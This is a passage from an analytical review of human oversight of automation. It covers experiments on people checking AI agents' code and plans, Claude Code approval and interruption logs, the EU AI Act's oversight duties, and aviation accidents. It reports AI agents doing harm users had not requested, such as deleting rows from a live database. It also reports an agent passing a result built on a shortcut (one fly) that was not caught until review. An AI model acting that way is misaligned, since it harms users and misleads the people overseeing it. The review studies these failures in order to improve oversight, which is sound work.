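| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways, bringing the total fixed to 28 of 71, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect. Many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. In the other nine failures, they had the evidence but misread it five times and failed to repair the code four times.

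Participants also rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79 per cent of the failures, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher, on average, on the task they got right.

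The researchers also recorded typing, mouse movements, gaze and heart rate. Neither gaze nor heart rate reliably distinguished success from failure. Participants who fixed a defect spent more of their time not typing, probably because they were reading and thinking. An employer who measured activity could mistake this for idleness. Successful participants also took longer, 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

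After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their functions had actually worked. They fixed 51 per cent of silent defects in the second round, up from 28 per cent in the first. Their checks were better aimed and they interpreted the results better, though they did not check more often. This is some evidence that people can learn to supervise agents. But participants may also have learned to expect traps, as one of them suggested, and people at work do not get such prompt feedback on the defects they miss.

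A visible failure may make people more careful only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this needs a larger test.

Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more widely with the defect, from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another. The overall figure of 39 per cent is therefore a poor guide to how often programmers would miss a real agent's mistakes, and the experiment is better evidence of where checking goes wrong.

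### Planning and choosing actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested what happens when people can choose an agent's actions. The study gave 248 online participants six simulated tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, and some could control each action by approving it, asking for a different one, or picking an action themselves and filling in the details. A quarter could do both and a quarter could do neither.

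| Who was in control | Tasks completed correctly |
|---|---|
| The agent planned and acted alone | 54% |
| The person controlled the actions | 53% |
| The person edited the plan | 47% |
| The person did both | 56% |

The differences between these averages were not statistically significant, but people's involvement had clear effects on some tasks. When planning the trip, the agent often picked an itinerary that did not fit the request. It got the task right 6 per cent of the time on its own and 23 per cent of the time when people controlled its actions. The agent's plan for setting an alarm was already perfect, and it succeeded 95 per cent of the time when nobody intervened but 75 per cent of the time when people edited the plan.

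Editing lowered the quality of all three plans that started out perfect, and clearly improved only one of the three flawed ones. Changing a good plan is a kind of false alarm. Across all six tasks, the plans' average quality was 3.8 out of 5 without editing and 3.6 or 3.7 with it. Editing also made the work more mentally demanding, hurried and frustrating.

Most people trusted the flawed plans. Among those who could not edit the plans, 3 to 21 per cent, depending on the plan, said they did not expect it to work. This trust was sometimes justified. The agent working alone completed the credit card payment correctly 78 per cent of the time, even though the plan for it was flawed.

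He et al. used GPT-3.5, a language model far weaker than current ones. A newer agent would produce fewer flawed plans, so people would have less to fix and more chances to make a good plan worse. It might also question a nonsensical edit, which GPT-3.5 did not do in this system.

People who controlled the actions could either approve or choose them, so we can't tell from the experiment which helps more. Onnasch and colleagues suggested that choosing actions keeps people familiar enough with the situation to recover from a failure. Researchers could test this with agents by having one group pick every action and another only approve the agent's picks, and planting the same error for both groups.

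### Several agents at once

Programmers who run several agents divide the work among them, answer their questions and approve their results in turn. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who regularly work this way, most often with three agents at a time. The developers sometimes failed to notice that an agent had stalled or was waiting for an answer, and after an interruption they struggled to recall what each agent was doing.

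The researchers then built a tool that helps divide the work, keeps a record of each agent and shows which one needs attention. Sixteen developers used it for one set of six small programming jobs and worked without it on another set, with 20 minutes for each set. With the tool, they finished an average of 5.7 jobs instead of 4.2 and completed 63 per cent more jobs per minute. They also had about one more agent running at the busiest moment. But they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents.

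Participants did not have to review the code in either condition, so the gain in speed does not account for the time needed to check it. If agents produce 63 per cent more code and the same share of it has silent defects, people have 63 per cent more defects to find. The tool seems useful for noticing which agent needs help, a real problem for people with several agents, but it does not help them tell whether a finished job is right.

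### Learning to program with AI help

In these experiments, people judged an agent's work with the skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether using AI affects that skill. Their participants did the task themselves and could consult a chat assistant, rather than supervising an agent, so the results concern people who choose what to do and how much help to take.

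Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to do two tasks with it. Half, selected at random, were allowed to use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

The group with AI scored 17 percentage points lower on the quiz. The averages were 50 and 67 per cent, according to *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*, an article on the trade news site PPC Land. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be closer to 15 percentage points. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without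 AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to solve them alone.

Scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write everything finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39 per cent. Another four who repeatedly asked it to fix or verify their code took 31 minutes and scored 24 per cent. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

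Both researchers had ties to Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools, so the result ran against their sponsor's interests. The result also fits other evidence. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments have repeatedly shown better performance with AI but no gain, or a loss, in what people can later do unaided. The outcome varies substantially with how people use the AI.

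The trial supports the prediction that people may never acquire a skill if a machine does the work. It doesn't show that experts lose skills they already have, and a quiz taken right after one session can't measure what people would remember months later. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm than a chat assistant because an agent's user has less reason to think about the task, but they did not test this. If they are right, beginners who rely on agents may stay at the skill level at which Dissanayake's participants fixed only one silent defect in six.

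Mitchell and colleagues want employers to schedule regular periods of work without AI, but this trial suggests that such a rule would be hard to enforce. In a pilot study, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. Providers must design them so that the people in charge can, where appropriate:

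- understand the system well enough to monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state

These rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July and they do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, which include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment, is 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into other products, the Portuguese law firm VdA gives 2 August 2028. An agent that writes ordinary software would usually not count as high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants would. The experiments with programmers are therefore only indirect evidence about the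 people Article 14 concerns.

The experiments cast most doubt on whether people can fulfil the duty to notice anomalies. Anthropic's testers caught 14 per cent of the dangerous commands, Dissanayake's participants fixed 39 per cent of the silent defects, and Grunde-McLaughlin's detected 13 of 24 wrong answers with either interface. In each case the information they needed was on the screen or could be found with a short test. The Act sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider could argue that its users were able to notice a problem even if most of them did not.

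For automation bias, Article 14 requires only that people remain aware of it, which a provider can achieve with a warning or a training course. But awareness may not be enough. Dissanayake's participants knew from the instructions that the automatic tests were incomplete, and they nearly always checked further, but they still left most of the silent defects unfixed. Qazi's physicians also scored lower when given wrong advice, despite their training.

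People had a working way to override the agent in all of these experiments. Anthropic's testers, for example, could have refused the dangerous command with one click. But people couldn't reliably tell when to override, and those who edited good plans in He's experiment show that they can also do it too readily. It is much harder for a provider to help people judge when to override than to give them a way to do it.

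The duty to stop a system is the least tested. No participant had to halt a running agent before it did harm, so these experiments provide no takeover times to compare with drivers'. Whether an agent halts quickly and in a safe state also depends on its engineering, and a provider can measure the stop delay without human participants.

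## Records of cars and AI agents in everyday use

Records of everyday use are more realistic than experiments because the failures that drivers and programmers meet are not staged. But the records are harder to interpret, because people choose for themselves when to use a system and how closely to watch it.

### Test drivers in California

California requires companies that test automated cars on its roads to report every year how often the automation disengaged. Early reports also had to state how long the driver took to regain manual control, according to *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time* (2019). Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' road tests from 2014 to 2017. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers. Liang and colleagues used these figures to calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds, less than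 half the average of 2.72 seconds that Zhang and colleagues found, mostly in simulators.

The overall mean largely reflects the faster manufacturers. No manufacturer had a mean below 0.83 seconds, so the slowest one accounted for at most about one in seven of the takeovers.

Being in a real car may explain part of the gap between test drivers and simulator volunteers. In a 2017 experiment by Eriksson's team, drivers took 4.56 seconds to complete the takeover in a simulator and 3.08 seconds in a real Tesla. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists this result among earlier studies.

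But test drivers also have a different job from customers. The rules require them to monitor the car at all times and be able to take over immediately. They expect failures because the test is meant to find them, and they often step in before the car prompts them. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's 2024 report on automated driving systems (ADS), *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS*, drivers started an average of 86 per cent of the disengagements in California's 2022 and 2023 reports, sometimes purely out of caution. A customer watching a film in a level 3 car does none of this, so carmakers should treat 1.14 seconds as close to the best a driver can do.

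Drivers can also misjudge how well they have taken over. Favaro's team had 40 volunteers take over on a bend in a simulator and told them to stay in their lane. The volunteers drifted out of it in 69 per cent of cases, yet all but one described their takeover as successful.

### Takeovers without a request

Customers with level 2 cars often take over without any request from the car. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers, mostly in North America. The recordings came from openpilot, a system that can either drive a car or only record what the factory automation does. Factory systems were driving in about two-thirds of the clips. Each clip runs from ten seconds before the automation disengaged to ten seconds after.

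Many takeovers were only the start of a planned turn, a lane change or a stop at a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver stayed in the lane or behind another car. In 65.6 per cent of the cases where these drivers braked or steered, they began before the automation disengaged. Takeover time can't be calculated for these cases because nobody knows when the driver first sensed a problem.

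The danger often grew briefly after the driver took over. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision, the number of seconds until the two would touch if neither changed speed. In 78.5 per cent of these cases, the time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after the disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the disengagement, on average. For example, a car 30 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of three seconds. If neither changes speed for 1.2 seconds, the gap shrinks to 18 metres and the time to collision to 1.8 seconds.

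The change of control may not have caused the danger. A car takes time to slow down however it was being driven before, and Wang and Zhou had selected cases in which the gap was still shrinking. Still, an engineer who stops measuring at disengagement will often miss the most dangerous part.

Wang and Zhou also looked at why drivers took over. They fitted a model to how drivers braked after taking over, then used it to simulate how a person would have driven in the seconds before. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead grew in their view (loomed) faster than it would have if the simulated human had been driving. Drivers may judge the automation by how they would brake themselves, although the link is only a correlation.

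The main limitation of these data is that every clip contains a takeover. Drivers who never noticed a hazard, like those who hit the obstacle on the Swedish test track, are missing from the data. The videos also show the road, not the driver, so researchers need other studies to learn where drivers were looking.

### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to volunteers for four weeks and recorded what the drivers did. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) summarises two of the resulting studies.

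In one month-long study, 29 people drove a Volvo that could steer and control its own speed. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the automation on than when driving by hand. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* divides them into groups of 10, 10 and 9. The first two groups were more likely to be distracted, or to have both hands off the wheel, in the second half of the month than in the first. The last group was distracted more than 30 per cent of the time throughout. Its cars had newer software, but the researchers had also recruited these drivers because they did a lot of motorway driving, so the software may not explain the difference.

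An earlier study by the same institutions compared partial automation with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts only the speed. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers using cruise control handled their phones more than when driving by hand, but were no more likely to take both hands off the wheel. Drivers using the Volvo's partial automation were more likely to take both hands off the wheel than when driving by hand. This fits Abbink's argument that drivers should keep steering.

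The other 2024 study followed 14 people as they drove a Tesla with partial automation, which was new to them. The car sensed force on the steering wheel and displayed a reminder if it detected none for a while. If the driver still did not respond, the car sounded alarms, then eventually slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip. The volunteers triggered 3,858 warnings in a little over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles. In about half of the warnings, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not moving it enough.

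Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent, while the rate of escalated warnings fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could wait before nudging the wheel. Cameras showed that, around the time of a reminder, they looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. A carmaker who saw only the fall in escalated warnings might wrongly conclude that drivers had become more attentive.

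With only 14 drivers, one unusual person can skew the results. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times the car locked someone out. A month is also too short to show whether drivers' attention would keep declining over a year or level off.

These data don't give a crash rate. American police record very roughly two crashes per million miles, or about 0.02 in 12,000 miles. Measuring an effect on crashes takes insurance claims or police reports on many thousands of cars. IIHS and a partner organisation published such analyses of Nissan and BMW models in 2024 and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. The automated steering may prevent about as many crashes as distraction causes, but crash totals cannot separate the two effects.

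### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Companies that sell AI agents have logs much like Tesla's record of reminders, but they have no camera pointed at the user. The most detailed public analysis is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the programming agent Claude Code.

At the time, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could switch to full automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped, and the median turn took about 45 seconds.

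One interpretation is that people grow complacent, as Parasuraman's volunteers did when an automated routine behaved predictably. Anthropic prefers the interpretation that experienced users stop checking each step and instead monitor the work, intervening when something goes wrong.

The rise in interruptions supports Anthropic's reading less than it seems to. A user who is asked to approve each action has little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse at the prompt. Interruptions should therefore rise somewhat when people switch to automatic approval, even if they watch no more closely. Suppose a user refuses 3 per cent of prompts, about the average in Claude Code. If a turn contains three prompts and each refusal is independent, the user will refuse at least one action in 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7 per cent of turns, which is about as often as experienced users interrupt. With more than three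 prompts per turn, refusals would occur in a larger share of turns than experienced users' interruptions do.

People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing information or a correction in 32 per cent. In 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone. An AI model sorted the interruptions into these categories, so the percentages are approximate.

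Experienced users also differ from new users in ways other than experience. The analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day, including weekends. People who disliked the agent or had a bad accident with it may have stopped using it long before that. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default setting pushes beginners towards approving each step.

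Inside Anthropic, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. People there may have been right to intervene less as the agent improved.

Both readings could be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. To choose between them, we would need to know how many serious mistakes users let through before and after they switched, which a log of interruptions does not record.

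Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. It classed only 0.8 per cent of them as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is reassuring for anyone who hopes people can repair an agent's mistakes afterwards, but it still amounts to about 8,000 actions. Some human involvement was apparent in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifying model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

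### What an approval rate leaves out

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's prompts, and suggested that many click through by reflex. They may well do so, and most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, but the approval rate alone is poor evidence of reflexive approval.

Imagine two people who each answer 1,000 prompts, of which 10 are harmful:

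| | Harmful actions refused | Good actions refused | Approval rate | Harmful actions approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful user | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% | 0 |
| Inattentive user | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% | 10 |

The two users have identical approval rates, yet one stops every harmful action and the other stops none. A user who made no mistakes would have a higher rate, 99 per cent. To estimate how many errors users miss, someone has to find out which approved actions were wrong, by inspecting a random sample or planting errors.

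The rate also covers only the prompts that people still see, and the people least willing to read prompts have probably stopped receiving them. About half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks switched off.

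Users reject plans much more often than commands, 39 per cent of the time. This doesn't necessarily mean that agents make more mistakes in plans, because a user may reject a plan after changing their mind or because they prefer another approach. He's experiment also showed that people can make a good plan worse. But the contrast suggests that the same users are willing to say no when they are asked only occasionally and the question is about the direction of the work. For example, a programmer may have firm views on how to reorganise a database but no opinion on each command that carries it out.

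### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also tried to measure the harm that was not prevented. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, all from account holders who had agreed to let it analyse their data. An AI model graded each session on two ten-point scales, one for the severity of any harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Level 7 on the severity scale means damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a database in use.

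Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained harm at level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in which an automatic check reviewed the actions. The share was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions. The risk in an ordinary session also depends on how many sessions the safety system flags, and that could differ between the two groups. In the following example, the session counts are invented but the percentages of flagged sessions are Anthropic's:

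| | Manual approval | Automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 96 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.096% |

With these invented counts, the automatic check looks better among flagged sessions, but more harm occurs under it overall. This would happen if agents that run without prompts did more things that look suspicious but are harmless. Other invented counts would make the check look even better than it does in Anthropic's figures.

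Users also chose their own mode. A programmer working on a live database may keep manual approval on because a mistake could do serious harm, and that programmer's agent has more opportunity to do level 7 damage than one editing a hobby project. The comparison is consistent with people missing a lot when they approve actions one at a time, but it can't show that switching to the automatic check would have cut the harm by more than half. To test that, Anthropic would have to assign the two modes at random and count harm in all sessions, including those that weren't flagged.

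### How developers check an agent's work

Logs record clicks, so researchers have to ask or observe people to learn what they examined before clicking. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used programming agents at least weekly. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers described checks at four points:

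| When | What developers did |
|---|---|
| Before giving the agent a task | Wrote standing instructions or listed things it must never delete, though some kept the default settings |
| While planning | Revised the plan with the agent, split the job into small parts, sometimes wrote the crucial lines themselves |
| While the agent worked | Rarely watched, but noticed if it ran for unusually long |
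| Afterwards | Compared the old and new code, ran tests, sometimes had another AI model review the result |

Most of these developers never made a point of following the agent's reasoning as it worked, which complicates Anthropic's reading of its interruption figures. Some also found it hard to correct an agent midway. One developer had learned to stop the agent, rewrite the request and start again, because redirecting it did not get it back on track. In a log, that would count as an interruption by someone supervising actively.

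However, the interviews took place in July and August 2025, when agents were less capable, and the developers mostly gave them small jobs that finished quickly. People may watch more, or differently, when an agent works for an hour. The sample was also only seventeen people, recruited partly through personal contacts, so percentages drawn from it are not reliable.

Checking afterwards was the kind of oversight the developers discussed most, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four shortcuts they used for it:

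- They treated the agent's plan as a true account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them.

All four shortcuts save time, and each fails in a predictable way. Checking the plan fails when the agent departs from it. Dissanayake's silent defects were designed to pass the required tests, so anyone who relied on those tests alone would have missed them all. Skimming catches a missing file more easily than a wrong calculation. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar territory is perhaps the riskiest shortcut, because that is where the person is least likely to notice an error. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked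 legit."

Another developer gave the same request to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. This is a good check if the agents make different mistakes, but their agreement is weak evidence that they are right if both learned the same mistake from similar training data.

Some developers checked the agent's work more closely than others. One read and approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, because colleagues would ask how it worked. Another, who was building a demonstration, was happy to let the agent "run wild". Checking also got more tiresome with every correction, because an agent asked to fix one thing might change several others, and the developer then had to read everything again. By the fifth round, a developer may well be tired of reading, and that round may contain a new mistake.

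For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which covers a broader range of agents, Melissa Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build or run them and carried out 20 case studies. They found that agents in real use were mostly simple and closely supervised. In 68 per cent of cases, the agent took at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74 per cent of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. A record of ten steps is short enough for a person to read. But these answers date from 2025, and the longest turns in Claude Code (the top one in a thousand) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

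### A correct result from one fly

Reading the record of what agents did soon becomes impractical. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report from the research institute Data & Society, describes a team of five agents that had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, a person would need about half an hour to read them, probably longer than it would take to look up the answer.

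Passi and Singh observed a computational biology laboratory where scientists test how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method is to average each fly's speed and then average across the flies. The agent instead used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result was within the accepted margin and the scientists at first thought the agent had succeeded.

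For example, suppose the light makes five flies speed up by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 millimetres per second. The average is 6, and an agent that looks only at the middle fly also reports 6. With another group of flies, the same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer. The scientists discovered the problem only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A supervisor who was satisfied with the number would have had no reason to do that.

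One of the scientists, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, also had a quick check for a different task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so two lines on a graph should move in opposite directions. If they don't, something has gone wrong. An expert can see this at a glance, and the check is better than general skimming because it tests the agent's work against a specific fact about flies.

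Even this check can miss errors. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them could shift every label by one video frame. The lines on the graph would still alternate, and the code would still run without errors.

The scientists could have prevented some mistakes by spelling out the method in their instructions, but they argued about how much to specify. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with sparse instructions. Detailed instructions cost more to run and took scientists' time to write. The team also worried that detailed instructions would give away so much of the solution that the test would no longer measure the agent's ability. An ordinary user would not mind giving away the solution, but might wonder whether enough work remained to be worth delegating.

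These scientists were evaluating agents, so their job was to find errors. They ran the agents under fixed conditions and examined the results afterwards instead of watching continuously. If even they at first accepted a result from one fly, researchers who only want to finish a paper will presumably accept such results more often. Data from one laboratory aren't enough to estimate how much more often.

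### Colonoscopy without the AI

Clicks and interviews show how people divide their attention, but not whether they are losing the skill to do the work themselves. The best evidence on skill loss from everyday work is still the colonoscopy study behind Gan and Gan's figures. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in 2025, using records from four centres in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during the examination. After introducing it, the centres did some colonoscopies with it and some without, depending on the date.

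Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 per cent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) after, which is the fall that Gan and Gan report. The difference of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

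Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had come to rely on the AI and become less attentive without it. A change in the mix of patients or a heavier workload could also explain the result. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The study also had no centres without AI for comparison, so the researchers could not rule out a general decline over that winter.

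The results with AI add to these doubts. In the second period, doctors using it found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3 per cent. This was higher than the 22.4 per cent for colleagues working without AI in the same months, but lower than the 28.4 per cent for doctors working without it in the first period. Since randomised trials have generally found that such systems raise detection, one would expect the figure with AI to be above 28.4 per cent. Either the doctors' skills had declined by more than the AI could make up for, or something else, such as workload or a healthier group of patients, lowered detection in both groups.

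Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors had not necessarily lost a skill. They may still have been able to recognize an adenoma but searched less thoroughly because they were used to waiting for the screen to mark it. Three months is a short time for experts who have done thousands of procedures to forget what a growth looks like. An employer could correct a habit much faster than it could restore a lost ability.

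A stronger test would follow hospitals that introduce AI at different times, using those still waiting as a comparison. It would keep the number of patients per doctor steady and also have the doctors examine recorded colonoscopies without AI or time pressure. If they got worse in the clinic but not on the recordings, the problem would be how they searched. If they got worse on both, they would probably have lost some of the skill itself.

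## Investigations of accidents and failed attempts to stop a machine

Accident investigators study a single event in far more detail than any usage log provides. They can often use flight recorders, sensor data and video to establish the order of events and how one led to another. They can also show that a designer's assumption was false, since that takes only one clear counterexample.

An investigation can't establish how often something happens. Uber's test cars had driven one route in Tempe, Arizona, about 50,000 times when one of them killed a pedestrian there in 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). One death in 50,000 trips is compatible with a true rate from about one in 9,000 to one in two million. Even that range is misleading, because nobody would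 be looking at this route if the death had not happened there.

Hindsight also distorts judgment. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about historical events and found that those who knew the outcome rated it more likely than those who did not. Someone reading about a crash already knows which of a dozen alarms mattered. Investigators can correct for this by looking at what other people did in the same situation when it ended well.

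### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic with two co-pilots in the cockpit while the captain rested. Search teams took almost two years to recover the flight recorders from the seabed. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigation authority, uses them to reconstruct the last minutes:

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
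|---|---|
| 0 s | Ice crystals have probably blocked the speed probes. One co-pilot says "I have the controls" and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds |
| 31 s | The speed on the left-hand display is correct again |
| 46 s | A continuous stall warning begins and lasts 54 seconds |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns, with the aircraft soon falling at about 10,000 feet per minute |
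| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea, killing all 228 people on board |

The first co-pilot took the controls almost immediately, so he did well by the usual measure of takeover time. But his inputs made the aircraft climb steeply and lose speed, and within a minute it was outside the limits within which it could fly.

The aircraft's computers had detected the fault through a check designed specifically to catch several blocked probes. But the crew's screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and no message named the speed readings as the cause. The screen also showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which may have led the co-pilot to worry about flying too fast. A different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning, so the crew may not have recognised the new sound.

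The stall warning then became misleading. It stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the computers treated such readings as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped.

The co-pilots had practised for unreliable speed readings a few months earlier, but that exercise had not included a stream of messages. They did not connect it with what was happening on the flight, a failure that is easier to blame in hindsight. BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings in cruise had also not carried out the emergency manoeuvre and had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. These omissions therefore seem to have been normal, but this flight differed from the others in its steep climb.

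BEA's explanation of the climb is less certain than its timeline because recorders capture words and control movements but not thoughts. *Startled* (Ranaudo, 2019) quotes BEA's view that the excessive inputs came from startle and "emotional shock" when the autopilot disconnected. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, like a gunshot, whereas surprise is a mismatch with what a person expected. A crew can experience both, but the two may need different remedies.

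Ranaudo also describes an experiment at Delft University of Technology on training for such events. Twenty airline pilots practised handling failures in a simulator. Ten knew in advance what would fail, and the other ten knew only that something would. All twenty then took the same test, which involved engine trouble and a weakened rudder. Nine of the ten who had trained with unpredictable failures landed successfully, compared with two of the other ten. Both groups reported the failures about equally quickly, so the unpredictable training seems to have improved what pilots did after noticing a problem.

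An AI agent can return control in a similarly confusing way, by stopping halfway through a job with a page of error messages that all have one cause. Its user has more time to find that cause than the co-pilots had, unless the half-finished job is doing harm in the meantime.

### What Boeing assumed pilots would do

In the Air France accident, designers relied on the crew to connect the symptoms with a procedure. Boeing made a more explicit assumption about the 737 MAX. Its MCAS software automatically tilted the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS was meant to act only when the nose was too high relative to the airflow, but a false reading from one sensor could trigger it. If a pilot corrected this with the switches on the control wheel, MCAS could act again five seconds later.

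The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, published in September 2019, compares Boeing's assumptions with what three crews did. Boeing expected pilots to recognise an unwanted movement readily and counter it immediately with the normal controls. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to follow a memorised procedure that included switching off the stabiliser's motor.

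| Flight | What the crew did |
|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | Countered several movements, switched the motor off, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, October 2018 | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not the last few completely. All 189 people on board died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, March 2019 | Countered the first movement partly and the second fully, then apparently switched the motor off. Later data suggest that it was on again shortly before the crash. All 157 people on board died |

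None of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. Even the crew that landed safely took time to find the solution and briefly undid it. Comparing the three helps guard against hindsight bias, because an investigator who looked only at that crew's success might conclude that the other two should have done the same.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The pilots felt the force on the controls and could see the trim wheel turning. In the real flights, the faulty sensor also made the captain's control column shake violently and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing had left these out of the test because it was assessing how pilots responded to the movement, whatever its cause. The airline crews therefore had to identify several problems at once instead of the single one the test pilots faced.

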